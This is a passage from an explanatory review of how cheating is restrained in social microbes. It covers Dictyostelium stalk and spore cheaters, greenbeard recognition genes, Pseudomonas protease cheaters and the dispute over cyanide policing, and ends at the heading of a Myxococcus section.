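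The lines had close to 100,000 chances to lose the ability to fruit, and none did. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of loss is probably below about 3 in 100,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that, at rates this low, a group descended from one cell could grow to the size of a blue whale before obligate cheaters became a problem.

As another comparison, Walker and colleagues examined lines that researchers had also mixed thoroughly but moved to fresh plates every 48 hours, before the cells could fruit, so cheating on the stalk would bring no benefit. None of the 2,060 clones they checked had completely lost the ability to fruit, although about 3% made misshapen fruiting bodies. The comparison isn't perfect, because these lines came from wild strains rather than the original laboratory strain, but it is further evidence that non-fruiting clones had spread by cheating.

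The mutations also look like the result of selection. Fourteen of the 24 lines had changes in the same gene, *grlG*, which codes for a receptor on the cell surface. This is very unlikely to have happened by chance alone. However, only changes in the first half of the gene were associated with the loss of fruiting, and Walker and colleagues could not explain why changes in the second half had also spread.

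Shorter stalks may also limit obligate cheaters, even when they have plenty of partners. In 2024, *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success* reported an experiment that mixed a wild strain with a non-fruiting cheater descended from it. With no cheaters, the fitted stalk height was about 1.6 mm. Each additional 10% of cheaters reduced it by about 0.13 mm, so stalks were about 40% shorter in a group that was half cheaters.

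If the cheater forced its partner to make all the stalk, stalks should have stayed at full height until cheaters made up about 80% of the cells. The steady decline in height fits self-promotion better. It also leaves the cheater's own spores on a shorter stalk, where they may be less likely to brush against a passing insect. However, the experiment didn't measure dispersal, and the earlier work with fruit flies compared upright fruiting bodies only with flattened ones. In the laboratory lines, researchers moved the spores by hand, so a short stalk didn't put the cheater at a disadvantage.

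### Recognition by the tgr genes

Wild amoebae may be surrounded by relatives just because they grow in patches. Medina and colleagues say that when each patch starts from a single cell, a few millimetres between patches are enough to produce high relatedness. Amoebae can also sort themselves by strain, using two neighbouring genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*.

These genes code for the variable surface proteins mentioned earlier. TgrC1 acts as a signal and TgrB1 as its receptor. All the strains in an area first gather in the same mound. Cells whose proteins bind well then stay together, while cells with sufficiently different versions form separate clumps and often separate slugs. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* (2017) found that natural differences in these genes let cells identify compatible partners. A "greenbeard" gene gives its carriers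 a recognisable mark and makes them help others who have it.

Ho, Hirose and colleagues tested in 2013 whether this sorting protects cooperators. They engineered cheaters and victims to carry different versions of the recognition genes. The victims largely escaped exploitation because they separated from the cheaters during development. When the team disrupted the separation, the victims lost some of their protection, so having different versions of the genes was not enough by itself.

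The same system gives little protection against a cheater with the right version. In *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024) removed *tgrB1* from some cells, which left them with the signal but no receptor. Fewer than 3% of these cells became spores when alone. When mixed with an equal number of normal cells, they made more than seven times as many spores as they did alone, while the normal cells made 24% fewer than they would have alone. The mutants were largely missing from the stalk.

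Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues then mixed mutants carrying one of two versions of *tgrC1* with normal strains of both types. The mutants gained only when their version matched their partner's. Cells that lacked both genes didn't gain either. A cheater therefore needs the right signal for its neighbours to accept it, but it doesn't need to do much of the work.

The mutant still made no more than half of the spores in an equal mixture, so it isn't a cheater by the fair-share measure. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues call it a partial cheater because it benefits from a stalk that it hardly helps to build. That fits the broader definition of a cheater as a strain that gains from others' cooperation while contributing less than its share.

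They also tested the opposite change, a mutation that keeps the receptor permanently active. Cells with this mutation gathered in the parts of the slug that become stalk, and their normal partners made 24% more spores than they did alone. With a second such mutation, the increase was 33%. The team calls this altruism, but the mutants' own spore production did not fall significantly, so the harm to them is less clear than the benefit to their partners.

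Recognition is also less strict than laboratory work on engineered strains might suggest. The review *Kin discrimination in Dictyostelium social amoebae* (2016) notes that when researchers mix wild clones in the laboratory, most fruiting bodies still contain more than one clone. Cells may sort by clone early on and then partly remix when slugs fuse. Early sorting could still reduce cheating if cells commit to becoming spore or stalk while they are among close relatives.

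*Temporal regulation of kin recognition maintains recognition-cue diversity and suppresses cheating* (Ho and Shaulsky, 2015) reports a sequence of this kind. Cells with a rare version of the recognition genes were at first shut out of the mound, but later rejoined it and produced spores. There was little cheating late in development, so letting them back in did the majority little harm. This helps explain how recognition genes stay diverse. If cells with a rare version never found partners, rare versions would die out, and eventually all cells would carry the same one and recognition would stop working.

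New versions of *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* also arise quickly. Holland, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Hypermutable hotspot enables the rapid evolution of self/non-self recognition genes in Dictyostelium*, sequenced ten genomes from *D. discoideum* and related amoebae. They found that the stretch of chromosome around the two genes constantly rearranges. One *D. discoideum* strain had a block of 29 genes where another had a completely different block of 53. Pieces of *tgrB1* and *tgrC1* had also recombined repeatedly, including in the regions that encode the parts of the two proteins that bind to each other. They found no strong sign that selection was maintaining the variety, so a high mutation rate may account for much of it.

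### Resistance and the dimA penalty

Cooperators can also evolve to be harder to cheat, such as the "noble resistors" that Khare and colleagues reported in *Cheater-resistance is not futile* (2009). Because the researchers had created these mutants and kept the cheater from evolving, it was unclear whether resistance would appear without their intervention.

Medina and colleagues describe two later experiments that suggest it does. In 2012, Hollis paired a strain with another that strongly cheated it, and the cheated strain evolved resistance. In 2015, Levin and colleagues went back to the lines that had evolved among strangers and mixed the obligate cheaters with other clones from the same populations. Those clones resisted the cheaters without cheating them in return. Resistance had therefore evolved before the cheaters could take over, which may be one reason why most of these lines still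 contained many clones that could fruit. But resistance might also favour stronger cheaters, which would in turn favour stronger resistance.

The gene *dimA* limits cheating in another way. During development, cells release a molecule called DIF-1, which causes some of them to become stalk. A cell needs *dimA* to respond to DIF-1, so we might expect a mutant without the gene to stay out of the stalk and form a larger share of the spores.

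Foster and colleagues found in 2004 that cells without *dimA* tend to avoid the stalk, but something also keeps them from becoming spores, so they end up with fewer spores than if they had cooperated. This is another case of pleiotropy, because the same mutation removes both a burden and a benefit of cooperating. Gilbert and colleagues contrast it with *fbxA*. Mutants without *fbxA* do very badly only among their own kind, so they can spread when relatedness is low, whereas mutants without *dimA* lose at any level of relatedness because they also do badly in mixed groups.

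Such a penalty helps the group only if mutations can't easily separate it from the advantage of cheating. Santorelli's screen found many genes in which mutations produce cheaters with no visible penalty, so linked penalties can prevent some kinds of cheating but not all.

### Why these restraints are not policing

High relatedness isn't policing, because no member of the group acts against the cheater. The shorter stalks in groups with many cheaters aren't policing either, since they result from the cheaters' failure to contribute, and they harm the cooperators too.

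Recognition comes closer to policing. Ho's experiment showed that sorting lowers a cheater's success, and the sorting depends on how other cells respond to the cheater. But the cells respond to a type of protein rather than to behaviour, so they accept even a *tgrB1* mutant if it carries a matching signal. Katoh-Kurasawa and colleagues conclude that the system works by including kin rather than excluding non-kin, which makes it even less like a penalty for cheating.

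Noble resistance is the hardest case to classify, because it could count as policing only on a loose reading of the definition. A resistant cell reduces what the cheater can gain from it but protects only itself, whereas a honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg removes the gain altogether, whoever the cheating would have harmed.

Researchers usually attribute the *dimA* penalty entirely to the mutant's own defect, in which case it is not policing. But Medina and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown. If normal cells turned out to be keeping the mutants out of the spores, the penalty would be the best candidate for policing in this species.

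None of the main restraints on cheating in *D. discoideum* is clearly policing, so the amoeba is not a clear example of a cooperative majority keeping cheaters in check. In the *fbxA* experiment, the mutant did better than normal cells only when at least three-quarters of the group were cooperators, and it did badly when surrounded by other cheaters. A large majority of cooperators therefore helped the cheater. Cheating stayed rare in the wild samples because cheaters and cooperators seldom shared a group.

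### Evidence from wild amoebae

Nobody can watch amoebae in the soil compete for places in a fruiting body, so some biologists doubt that cheating in the laboratory reflects a real conflict in nature. One reason for doubt is that a strain that makes more spores doesn't necessarily leave more descendants. Wolf and colleagues found in 2015 that such strains tend to make smaller spores, which are less likely to survive, so an apparent cheater might gain nothing. Two years later, Votaw and Ostrowski found no such relationship when they compared averages for each strain, so it is uncertain how often this trade-off matters.

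A strain may also seem to be a victim of cheating because more of its starving amoebae stay out of the mound. It then makes fewer spores in a mixture, but these "loners" can start feeding at once if food returns soon, while spores still have to germinate. To tell how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many loners there are in soil and how long they live.

Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low relatedness for ten rounds of fruiting. The same strain won in all twelve high-relatedness populations, while three strains did well at low relatedness. Relatedness affected which strains persisted, but cheating ability did not explain the difference. Although mutants in other experiments show what cheating can do,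 natural strains also differ in other ways that can matter more.

Some biologists have gone further and argued that stalk cells don't cooperate at all. They think every cell tries to become a spore, and the weaker ones lose. Strength does affect the outcome, since cells fed with glucose are more likely to become spores, and cells weakened with acid are less likely to. But this doesn't explain why the losers go on to build an elaborate stalk.

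In 2018, Noh and colleagues tested the two views by comparing harmful mutations in genes active in stalk cells with those in genes active in spore cells. Selection removes such mutations less effectively from a gene that few cells use. If only a cell's own reproduction mattered, genes used by the fifth of cells that form the stalk should be at least four times as variable as genes used by the spores. If stalk cells benefit relatives, and relatedness is between 0.86 and 0.97, stalk genes should be only 1.03 to 1.17 times as variable. The measurements fitted the second prediction. This is good evidence that helping relatives has shaped the stalk in nature, though it doesn't show how much cheating occurs in the wild.

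Past conflict can also leave traces in genes. If new forms of cheating and resistance repeatedly replaced older ones, the genes involved should change unusually fast. If cheaters do well only while they are rare, cheating and cooperative versions of the genes should coexist for a long time. Washington University in St. Louis' *Do cheaters have an evolutionary advantage?* describes a project that sequenced 20 strains from soil in the eastern United States and found that the genes from the earlier cheater screen fit the pattern of long coexistence. Noh and colleagues, however, found rapid change in 79 genes that become more or less active when strains mix.

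Medina and colleagues consider the two results together to be strong evidence that cheating has been important in the wild. The results make it hard to believe that these genes evolve like any others, but they point to different kinds of conflict, and many genes used in development have other functions that selection could also be acting on. In the Virginia samples, between 8% and 23% of wild fruiting bodies were mixed, which leaves some opportunity for cheating, but much less than in a laboratory mixture.

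It is also unclear why mutants like *chtB* haven't spread through wild populations, if cheating really has no disadvantage for them. They may have a disadvantage that laboratory tests miss, like the *csaA* mutants, which cheat on a plate but fail on soil.

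## Public-goods cheating and disputed policing in Pseudomonas

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is a common bacterium that can infect burns and the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It depends on several public goods, and mutants that stop making them can spread. The slime mould offers no clear case of policing, but some microbiologists think that cooperating *P. aeruginosa* cells police cheaters by poisoning them with cyanide. Others have tested this directly and found no effect.

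### Siderophores

Siderophores, which cells release to capture iron, are one of the public goods. *Microbial Primer*, a short introduction to bacterial cooperation, notes that cells produce fewer of them where iron is plentiful and the benefit is lower.

In 2004, Griffin, West and Buckling tested when siderophore producers can compete successfully with a non-producing mutant. They grew the two in competition over several rounds. In some treatments each group of cells descended from a single clone, and in others from two. Producers did better when the cells within a group were closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

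The benefit of relatedness was smaller when every group supplied the same number of cells to the next round. A group of producers grows more than a group of cheaters, but the extra growth gives it no advantage if it can't send out more descendants. Cooperation therefore depends on whether groups can compete with each other, as well as on how closely related their members are.

A thicker medium also favors producers. The Scientist's *Cooperation and Cheating* describes an experiment in which Rolf Kümmerli's group grew producers and non-producers in a viscous medium. The siderophores spread less far, and the producers' fitness rose. Producers benefit because more of the iron reaches them and their relatives, so neither of these restraints is policing.

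### Digesting protein together

The other well-studied public good is a group of proteases, enzymes that the cells release to digest protein. To study them, researchers usually grow the bacteria on casein, the main protein in milk. The proteases cut the casein into amino acids and short chains of them, which any nearby cell can absorb.

Cells control these enzymes through quorum sensing, in which signal molecules build up as cells become dense and switch on particular genes. *P. aeruginosa* has two linked quorum-sensing circuits. In the Las circuit, the protein LasR detects the signal and switches on protease genes. It also switches on the Rhl circuit, whose detector is RhlR. Together the two circuits control about 300 genes.

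A *lasR* mutant lacks working LasR, so it doesn't respond to the Las signal and makes very little protease. It can't sustain growth on casein alone, which makes it an obligate cheater on that food. Discover's *Cooperating bacteria are vulnerable to slackers* describes two experiments from 2007 that showed how such mutants spread.

Diggle and colleagues mixed mutants with normal bacteria in a liquid where protein was the only food. Mutants that could not respond to the signal rose from 1% to 45% of the population in two days. Mutants that responded to the signal but did not make it rose from 3% to 66%. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators increased about 80-fold in the first mixture and 60-fold in the second.

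Sandoz and colleagues started with only normal bacteria. After growing them on protein for 12 days, they isolated cells that made hardly any protease, all with mutations in *lasR*, a key quorum-sensing gene. Within 20 days, such cheaters made up 40% of the cultures. In similar experiments since then, according to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*, *lasR* mutants have appeared in fewer than 100 generations and levelled off at 25% to 50%.

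### Why cultures crash

Cheaters grow more slowly as they become common, because fewer cells are making protease. This slowdown doesn't save the cooperators, which face the same shortage and still use resources to make the enzyme.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, showed this in a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows constantly while an equal volume of culture flows out. Cells must divide fast enough to replace those that are washed away. In their model, D is the rate at which the outflow removes cells, F is the growth rate that the digested food allows, and Q is the share of a cooperator's resources that goes into protease. The net growth rates are

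cooperators: (1 − Q)F − D

cheaters: F − D

When cooperators are alone and their numbers are steady, their net growth is zero, so F = D/(1 − Q). A cheater that arrives at this point has a net growth rate of

D/(1 − Q) − D = DQ/(1 − Q)

This is above zero whenever making protease uses any resources. If protease took a tenth of a cooperator's resources, the cheaters would at first double about every 52 hours at the experiment's flow rate (D = 0.12 per hour). As they spread, there is less protease for each cell and F falls. Eventually neither type can grow as fast as it is washed out.

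The experiment mostly matched the model. Two cultures containing only cooperators stayed at a steady density for eight days. Lynn and colleagues then started four mixed cultures with 10% *lasR* mutants. In three of them, cheaters rose to about 80% and the density fell below what the instruments could detect. In the fourth, the cheaters declined and a thin population survived, which would fit a mutation that helped the cooperators.

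Most other experiments use batch culture, in which researchers move a small sample to fresh medium every day. Cells that run out of food stay in the tube, so a crash appears as a culture that fails to grow after a transfer. Sandoz found that with enough cheaters, the signal could also become too dilute to switch on protease. But many cheaters acquired further mutations that restored protease production, usually in time to prevent a crash.

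Each transfer also carries over some protease from the old tube. *Seeding Public Goods Is Essential for Maintaining Cooperation in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that removing this enzyme made cultures of both a laboratory strain and bacteria from a burn patient collapse quickly. The stability of batch cultures therefore depends partly on how researchers transfer them.

Nothing in the model stops cheaters from taking over, yet in many casein cultures *lasR* mutants level off and the bacteria keep growing for weeks. Microbiologists disagree about why.

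### The case for cyanide

*P. aeruginosa* makes hydrogen cyanide, which blocks an enzyme that most cells need in order to use oxygen. Both quorum-sensing circuits help switch on the genes for making it. In *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015) proposed that cooperators use this cyanide to police *lasR* mutants. If quorum sensing also controls resistance to cyanide, a mutant that stops responding to the signal would lose that resistance as well as its protease.

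The main evidence for policing came from disabling cyanide production in the cooperators. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018) recount in *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters* that cheaters outcompeted cooperators that lacked either *hcnC*, a gene for the cyanide-making enzyme, or *rhlR*. Producing cyanide, the proposed means of policing, also slowed the cooperators' own growth.

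Yan and colleagues then used the idea to explain an older observation that *lasR* mutants level off when the medium contains ammonium sulfate, a source of nitrogen, but often take over when it doesn't. In one test, the team started cultures with 1% *lasR* mutants and followed them for seven days. With ammonium sulfate, the mutants settled at about 20%. Without it, they increased rapidly in all five cultures, four of which collapsed.

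Cells can turn the amino acid glycine into cyanide or break it down into ammonia and carbon dioxide. The team found that ammonia from outside the cell reduces the activity of the genes for breaking glycine down, which leaves more glycine for making cyanide. In mixed cultures, ammonium sulfate roughly doubled the activity of *hcnC* in the cooperators.

A simpler explanation is still possible despite this link to cyanide. Without ammonium sulfate, cells must get both carbon and nitrogen from casein, so they depend more on protease, and cooperating may reduce their fitness more.

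A further experiment supports a role for cyanide more directly. The team removed the cells from mixed cultures and added the remaining liquid to growing *lasR* mutants. Liquid from cultures with ammonium sulfate slowed the mutants' growth, but liquid from cultures whose cooperators lacked *hcnC* did not. So the cultures seemed to contain something harmful that depended on cyanide production. However, it would favour cooperators only if it harmed cheaters more.

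### A direct test

Parker Smith and colleagues tested the idea in *Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide*. They mixed 1% *lasR* mutants with 99% cooperators on casein. The cooperators were either normal or lacked *hcnB*, another gene for the cyanide-making enzyme. If cyanide restrains cheaters, the mutants should do better among cooperators that can't make it.

After 24 hours, the *lasR* mutants had increased in every mixture, and their fitness relative to the cooperators was the same with and without cyanide production. The team continued some cultures for three days and still found no sign of policing.

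The team also varied the air supply, because cells make more cyanide when oxygen is short and the gas escapes from well-aired tubes. Cyanide built up to roughly 100 micromolar with little air, but they could not detect any with plenty of air, as in the earlier policing experiments. The cheaters' fitness didn't depend on cyanide in either condition.

To test cyanide sensitivity separately, the researchers grew each strain alone with 100 micromolar cyanide in a rich broth, where growth doesn't depend on protease. The cyanide slowed normal cells and *lasR* mutants equally. A strain lacking two sets of resistance genes grew far worse, so the dose was high enough to reveal sensitivity.

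The team also measured how active the resistance genes were. One set responded strongly to cyanide even in *lasR* mutants. The other, *cioAB*, was already fairly active in dense cultures, and its activity changed at most twofold. Smith and colleagues concluded that cheaters can switch on resistance without quorum sensing.

They offered other explanations for the 2015 results. Cooperators without *rhlR* also make less protease, so fewer cheaters may be enough to crash the culture. The *hcnC* mutant had grown much faster than normal cells even with plenty of air, whereas Smith's *hcnB* mutant grew at the normal rate. The long experiments also gave new mutations time to appear and affect the outcome.

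This is strong evidence that cyanide doesn't slow the early spread of *lasR* mutants under these conditions, but weaker evidence about why the mutants level off weeks later. In the three-day cultures, replicates began to differ after the first day, probably because of new mutations. With only three replicates of each mixture, a small effect would also be hard to see.

### A resistance enzyme

A few months later, Yan, Asfahl and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite result about cyanide resistance in *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations*. They grew normal cells and *lasR* mutants separately with different amounts of cyanide, then compared the cell counts after 16 hours with those of untreated cultures. The concentration that halved the count was about 470 micromolar for normal cells and 60 micromolar for the mutants.

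Yan and colleagues traced the difference to *cioAB*, the genes for an enzyme that lets cells use oxygen even when cyanide is present. With cyanide in the medium, normal cells had eight times as much *cioA* transcript (the working copy of the gene's instructions) as cells with neither quorum-sensing detector. They concluded that cells switch on the enzyme only when they have working quorum sensing and are exposed to cyanide. This would explain why earlier searches, done without added cyanide, had not listed these genes as part of the quorum-sensing system.

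The team also tested whether the *lasR* mutants failed to switch on resistance only because they weren't making cyanide themselves. They engineered both strains to make cyanide when given a certain sugar. The *lasR* mutant then did worse against normal cells, which suggests that cyanide harms it more and that making cyanide doesn't switch on its protection.

The team then removed *cioA* from the cooperators. Cheaters reached about half of the population within three days, and the cultures could not continue past the fifth day. Copper sulfate, which reduces *cioA* activity in normal cells, also led to a crash.

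These crashes show that cooperators need protection from their own cyanide, but they don't show that ordinary cheaters lack that protection. The cheaters that competed with the altered cooperators still had working *cioA* genes. If they could switch those genes on, as Smith's results suggest, they would have had an advantage over the altered cooperators anyway. The comparisons between unaltered cooperators and *lasR* mutants are therefore the more important evidence for policing, and their results conflict with Smith's.

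### Comparing the two sets of results

| | Smith and colleagues | Yan and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Food in mixed cultures | Casein | Casein |
| Change to the cooperators | Removed cyanide production | Removed or reduced cyanide resistance |
| Length of mixed cultures | One to three days | Several days, until some crashed |
| Air supply when adding cyanide | Low | Shaken tubes, with no separate low-air test |
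| Effect of 100 micromolar cyanide | Same in cooperators and *lasR* mutants | Cooperators survived 3.5 times as well |
| *cioAB* in *lasR* mutants | Active without quorum sensing | Not switched on |

Both teams added cyanide to versions of the same rich broth, and both tried 100 micromolar, so the choice of food can't explain their disagreement about sensitivity. The air supply may matter, because it affects how much cyanide stays in the tube and which oxygen-using enzymes the cells need. The teams also measured gene activity in different ways and at different cyanide concentrations (25 micromolar for Smith and 150 for Yan).

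Neither team repeated the other's experiments exactly. To settle the question, a laboratory could grow normal cooperators and cooperators that make no cyanide side by side with *lasR* mutants, at both levels of aeration, and measure cyanide throughout. The experiment would also need to run for several weeks and include sequencing the bacteria, to separate the effect of cyanide from that of new mutations.

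The policing explanation has another difficulty. If cyanide holds cheaters back, a *lasR* mutant that switched on resistance without quorum sensing should spread. Yan and colleagues say that such mutants did not seem to appear even in experiments lasting 30 days. They suggest that policing is too mild to favour them strongly, since cheaters still reach about 20%. But we would also expect no new resistant mutants if *lasR* mutants are already resistant.

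### Later tests

Cultures without cyanide production crashed again in a newer study. In *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025) grew bacteria on casein and transferred them daily. In normal cultures of the laboratory strain PAO1, they first detected cheaters after 20 days, and the cheaters reached 20% to 40%. In four cultures without *hcnC*, cheaters appeared as early as day 10 and reached higher levels, and the cultures soon stopped growing.

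This makes it less likely that the 2015 result was a fluke, but the two studies aren't fully independent. E. Peter Greenberg co-authored both papers, and the experiment again used an *hcnC* mutant over a long period in which other mutations could arise. It shows that cultures of this mutant are less stable, but not that cyanide harms the cheaters.

At least one strain restrains cheaters without cyanide. Chen and colleagues also studied CI27, a patient strain that has lost its cyanide genes, and cheaters never reached 10% in any of five CI27 cultures. CI27 carries several dormant viruses in its DNA, and one, RC3, kills *lasR* mutants. When the team grew a *lasR* mutant of CI27 in conditions that did not require protease, most of its cells burst after about a week, while normal cells were largely unharmed.

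The team then put RC3 into a laboratory strain that makes no cyanide and mixed that strain with 10% *lasR* mutants carrying the same virus. All 11 cultures kept growing through the last transfer. In 11 similar cultures without the virus, cheaters spread faster and every culture had failed by the fifth transfer.

Whether this counts as policing is debatable. When cheaters are rare, most of the free viruses around them probably come from cooperators, so cooperators may contribute to the cheaters' deaths. But *lasR* mutants also burst when no cooperators are present, so their vulnerability to the virus looks more like a side effect of the mutation than policing.

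Cruz, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *RhlR-mediated cooperation in cystic fibrosis-adapted isolates of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, found another restraint on cheaters that cyanide doesn't explain. They studied four strains from patients in which LasR no longer worked and RhlR controlled protease instead. In three of the strains, *rhlR* mutants behaved as cheaters and rose from 10% of the population to between 50% and 70% within three days. In the fourth, E90, they lost to the cooperators.

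E90 cooperators that couldn't make cyanide still beat the *rhlR* mutants. The mutants fell behind at some point between 10 and 24 hours, as the culture became crowded, but liquid from an old E90 culture did not slow their growth. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the harmful factor may break down quickly, escape as a gas or stay attached to the cells. Alternatively, the mutants may have lost something they need for themselves.

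Cyanide may still protect public goods against other species. In *Quorum Sensing Protects Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*, Smalley, An and colleagues (2015) grew *P. aeruginosa* with another bacterium, *Burkholderia multivorans*, on food that neither could use without *P. aeruginosa*'s protease. Cyanide and other quorum-controlled poisons prevented *B. multivorans* from cheating. This fits Smith's suggestion that cyanide production evolved as a weapon against competitors or hosts, whatever its effect on *lasR* mutants.

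### Pyocyanin

Researchers have proposed a second weapon, pyocyanin, a blue-green pigment that *P. aeruginosa* releases under the control of quorum sensing. Pyocyanin reacts with oxygen to form harmful products such as hydrogen peroxide. *Pyocyanin Restricts Social Cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Castañeda-Tamez, Ramírez-Peris and colleagues, 2018) reported that the pigment impairs cheaters that lack quorum sensing.

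The results on cyanide make this plausible. Yan and colleagues found in 2019 that normal cells survive hydrogen peroxide better than *lasR* mutants do. When they added catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide, cheaters became a large share of the culture and it could no longer grow. They interpreted this as evidence that cyanide restrains cheaters, because cyanide makes sensitive cells produce harmful forms of oxygen. But catalase would also protect cheaters from pyocyanin, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two toxins.

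Pyocyanin could also explain some of the 2015 results. Smith and colleagues point out that *rhlR* mutants don't make it, so removing *rhlR* from cooperators disables both proposed weapons, cyanide and pyocyanin. Pyocyanin doesn't explain the results for the *hcnC* mutants, which lack only the cyanide-making enzyme.

However, *lasR* mutants can also make pyocyanin. *Stationary Phase-Specific Virulence Factor Overproduction by a lasR Mutant of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that they contributed pyocyanin to a mixed culture on casein, where they depended on normal cells for protease. A strain can therefore cheat on one public good while contributing to another. If pyocyanin harms cheaters, some of the harm may come from pyocyanin that cheaters release.

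In E90, removing a gene that cells need to make pyocyanin had no more effect than removing cyanide. But Cruz and colleagues tested the two changes separately, so either poison alone might have been enough to restrain the mutants.

### Private benefits and other restraints

Quorum sensing can also restrain cheaters without poison, because a *lasR* mutant loses a private enzyme along with its protease. This enzyme, nucleoside hydrolase, stays inside the cell's outer layers and lets the cell feed on adenosine, a building block of genetic material.

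Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg tested the effect of this private benefit in 2012. LabMedica's *Metabolic Incentives to Cooperate Controlled by Bacterial Quorum Sensing* reports that when the researchers made cooperation burdensome, cheaters took over and the population collapsed. When conditions favoured the private enzymes, there were fewer cheaters and cooperation remained stable. According to the review *Sharing the sandbox*, adding adenosine to the medium held back the evolution of quorum-sensing mutants.

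Other researchers questioned whether the private enzyme was responsible, because cells might quickly adapt to live mainly on adenosine. They would then no longer need protease, and *lasR* mutants would gain nothing by cheating. In *Dynamics of cheater invasion in a cooperating population of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Feng, Kostylev and colleagues (2019) tested competition more directly and found that quorum-sensing cells beat *lasR* mutants when adenosine was present. More of the mutants died, so extra food was not the cooperators' only advantage.

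Like the *dimA* penalty in slime moulds, the loss of a private enzyme comes from the mutation itself, so it depends on which part of the system is broken. A mutant that makes no signal can still respond to its neighbours' signal and switch on the private enzyme. Mund, Diggle and Harrison (2017), in *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats*, found that such mutants outcompeted normal cells even where growth required a private enzyme.

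The connection may also be an accident. *Why Quorum Sensing Controls Private Goods* (Schuster, Sexton and Hense, 2017) argues that quorum sensing controls private enzymes for other reasons and that the restraint on cheaters is a by-product. For example, adenosine may be common in nature mainly where cells are dense, so quorum sensing would turn on the enzyme when it is likely to be useful. Mutations could also separate control of the private enzyme from control of the public one, and cheaters would then escape the penalty.

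Cooperators can limit their losses by cooperating less when cheaters are common. Allen, McNally and colleagues (2016), in *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats*, found that normal cells in dense populations made more signal and protease when more of their neighbours were cooperators rather than *lasR*-like cheaters. Making less when cheaters are common leaves less for them to exploit and lets cooperation survive at lower relatedness. However, Yan and colleagues cite earlier evidence from casein cultures that each cooperator makes more of the quorum-controlled products when cheaters are present, so cells may not respond the same way under all conditions.

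Beneficial mutations may explain part of the levelling-off. Some mutations help cells take up digested protein, whether or not the cells make protease. If cooperators make up 99% of a young culture, such a mutation is 99 times as likely to arise in a cooperator as in a cheater, and that cooperator's descendants can then outgrow the cheaters. This can only delay the spread of cheaters, because a cell with the mutation can later lose *lasR* as well. All three cheaters that Chen and colleagues sequenced from CI27 had both a *lasR* mutation and a *psdR* mutation, which speeds up growth on casein.

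### Are lasR mutants in patients cheaters?

*P. aeruginosa* infects nearly half of adults with cystic fibrosis, and *lasR* mutants are common in long-lasting infections. The mutants may spread there by cheating, as they do on casein. Smith and colleagues note that researchers have shown cheating in experimental infections. The bacteria often live in biofilms, layers of cells held together by slime, and *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* (2012) found that cheating also occurs in biofilms and makes them thinner.

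However, a mutation that helps cells cheat when grown on casein could spread in a lung for other reasons. D'Argenio and colleagues reported in 2007 that losing *lasR* makes cells grow better on certain amino acids and tolerate an antibiotic that doctors often use against *P. aeruginosa*. Lung mucus contains free amino acids, so a cell there may not need protease from its neighbours. A mutant that spreads because it grows better on amino acids isn't cheating, even if it makes no protease.

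A broken *lasR* gene is not enough to identify a cheater, because many *lasR* mutants from patients still make protease. Cruz and colleagues tested *rhlR* mutants of four strains that lacked working LasR. The parent strains could grow on casein without help because RhlR had taken over control of protease. They are cooperators on casein, and cells that lose RhlR can cheat by using that protease.

This change of control may help explain why *rhlR* mutants are rare in patients. Chen, Déziel and colleagues studied E80, another patient strain that relies on RhlR, in *Social cheating in a Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum-sensing variant* (2019). Its *rhlR* mutants were more sensitive to cyanide, which may be why they did not spread, although cyanide made no such difference in E90. The cheaters that emerged in E80 had defects in a third signalling system and caused rapid crashes.

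Some patient strains hardly fit the laboratory pattern. Guadarrama-Orozco, Esquivel-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the paradigm*, grew two cystic fibrosis strains, both with working LasR, on casein. In one, many cells stopped making protease almost immediately, but most later started again. In the other, permanent non-producers appeared slowly, never became common and caused no crash. None of these non-producers had a mutation that disabled *lasR*, and they grew better than laboratory-made *lasR* mutants, even on amino acids, where there was no protease to exploit.

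Strains collected late in an infection can't show how their ancestors spread. *lasR* mutants might first have spread by using their neighbours' protease and only later started making their own through RhlR. To find out, researchers would need samples from the same patients over many years, beginning before the mutants became common. They would also need to test whether early mutants grow better beside normal cells than alone, with the nutrients and oxygen levels found in the lung.

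## Policing that evolved in the laboratory in Myxococcus

Pauline Manhes and Gregory Velicer tested whether policing would evolve in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* if cooperators kept meeting the same cheater, and they reported in 2011 that it did. Earlier work on the species had shown that unchecked cheaters can drive whole populations extinct.

*M. xanthus* lives in soil and feeds on other microbes, which it kills and digests with secreted compounds. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather, exchange chemical signals and build a fruiting body, much as slime mould amoebae do. But only a small minority of the cells become spores (Schaal, Manhes and Velicer, 2024, *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*). The others die or remain ordinary rod-shaped cells, so a cell is much less likely to become a spore than in the slime mould.

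### Cheating on signals

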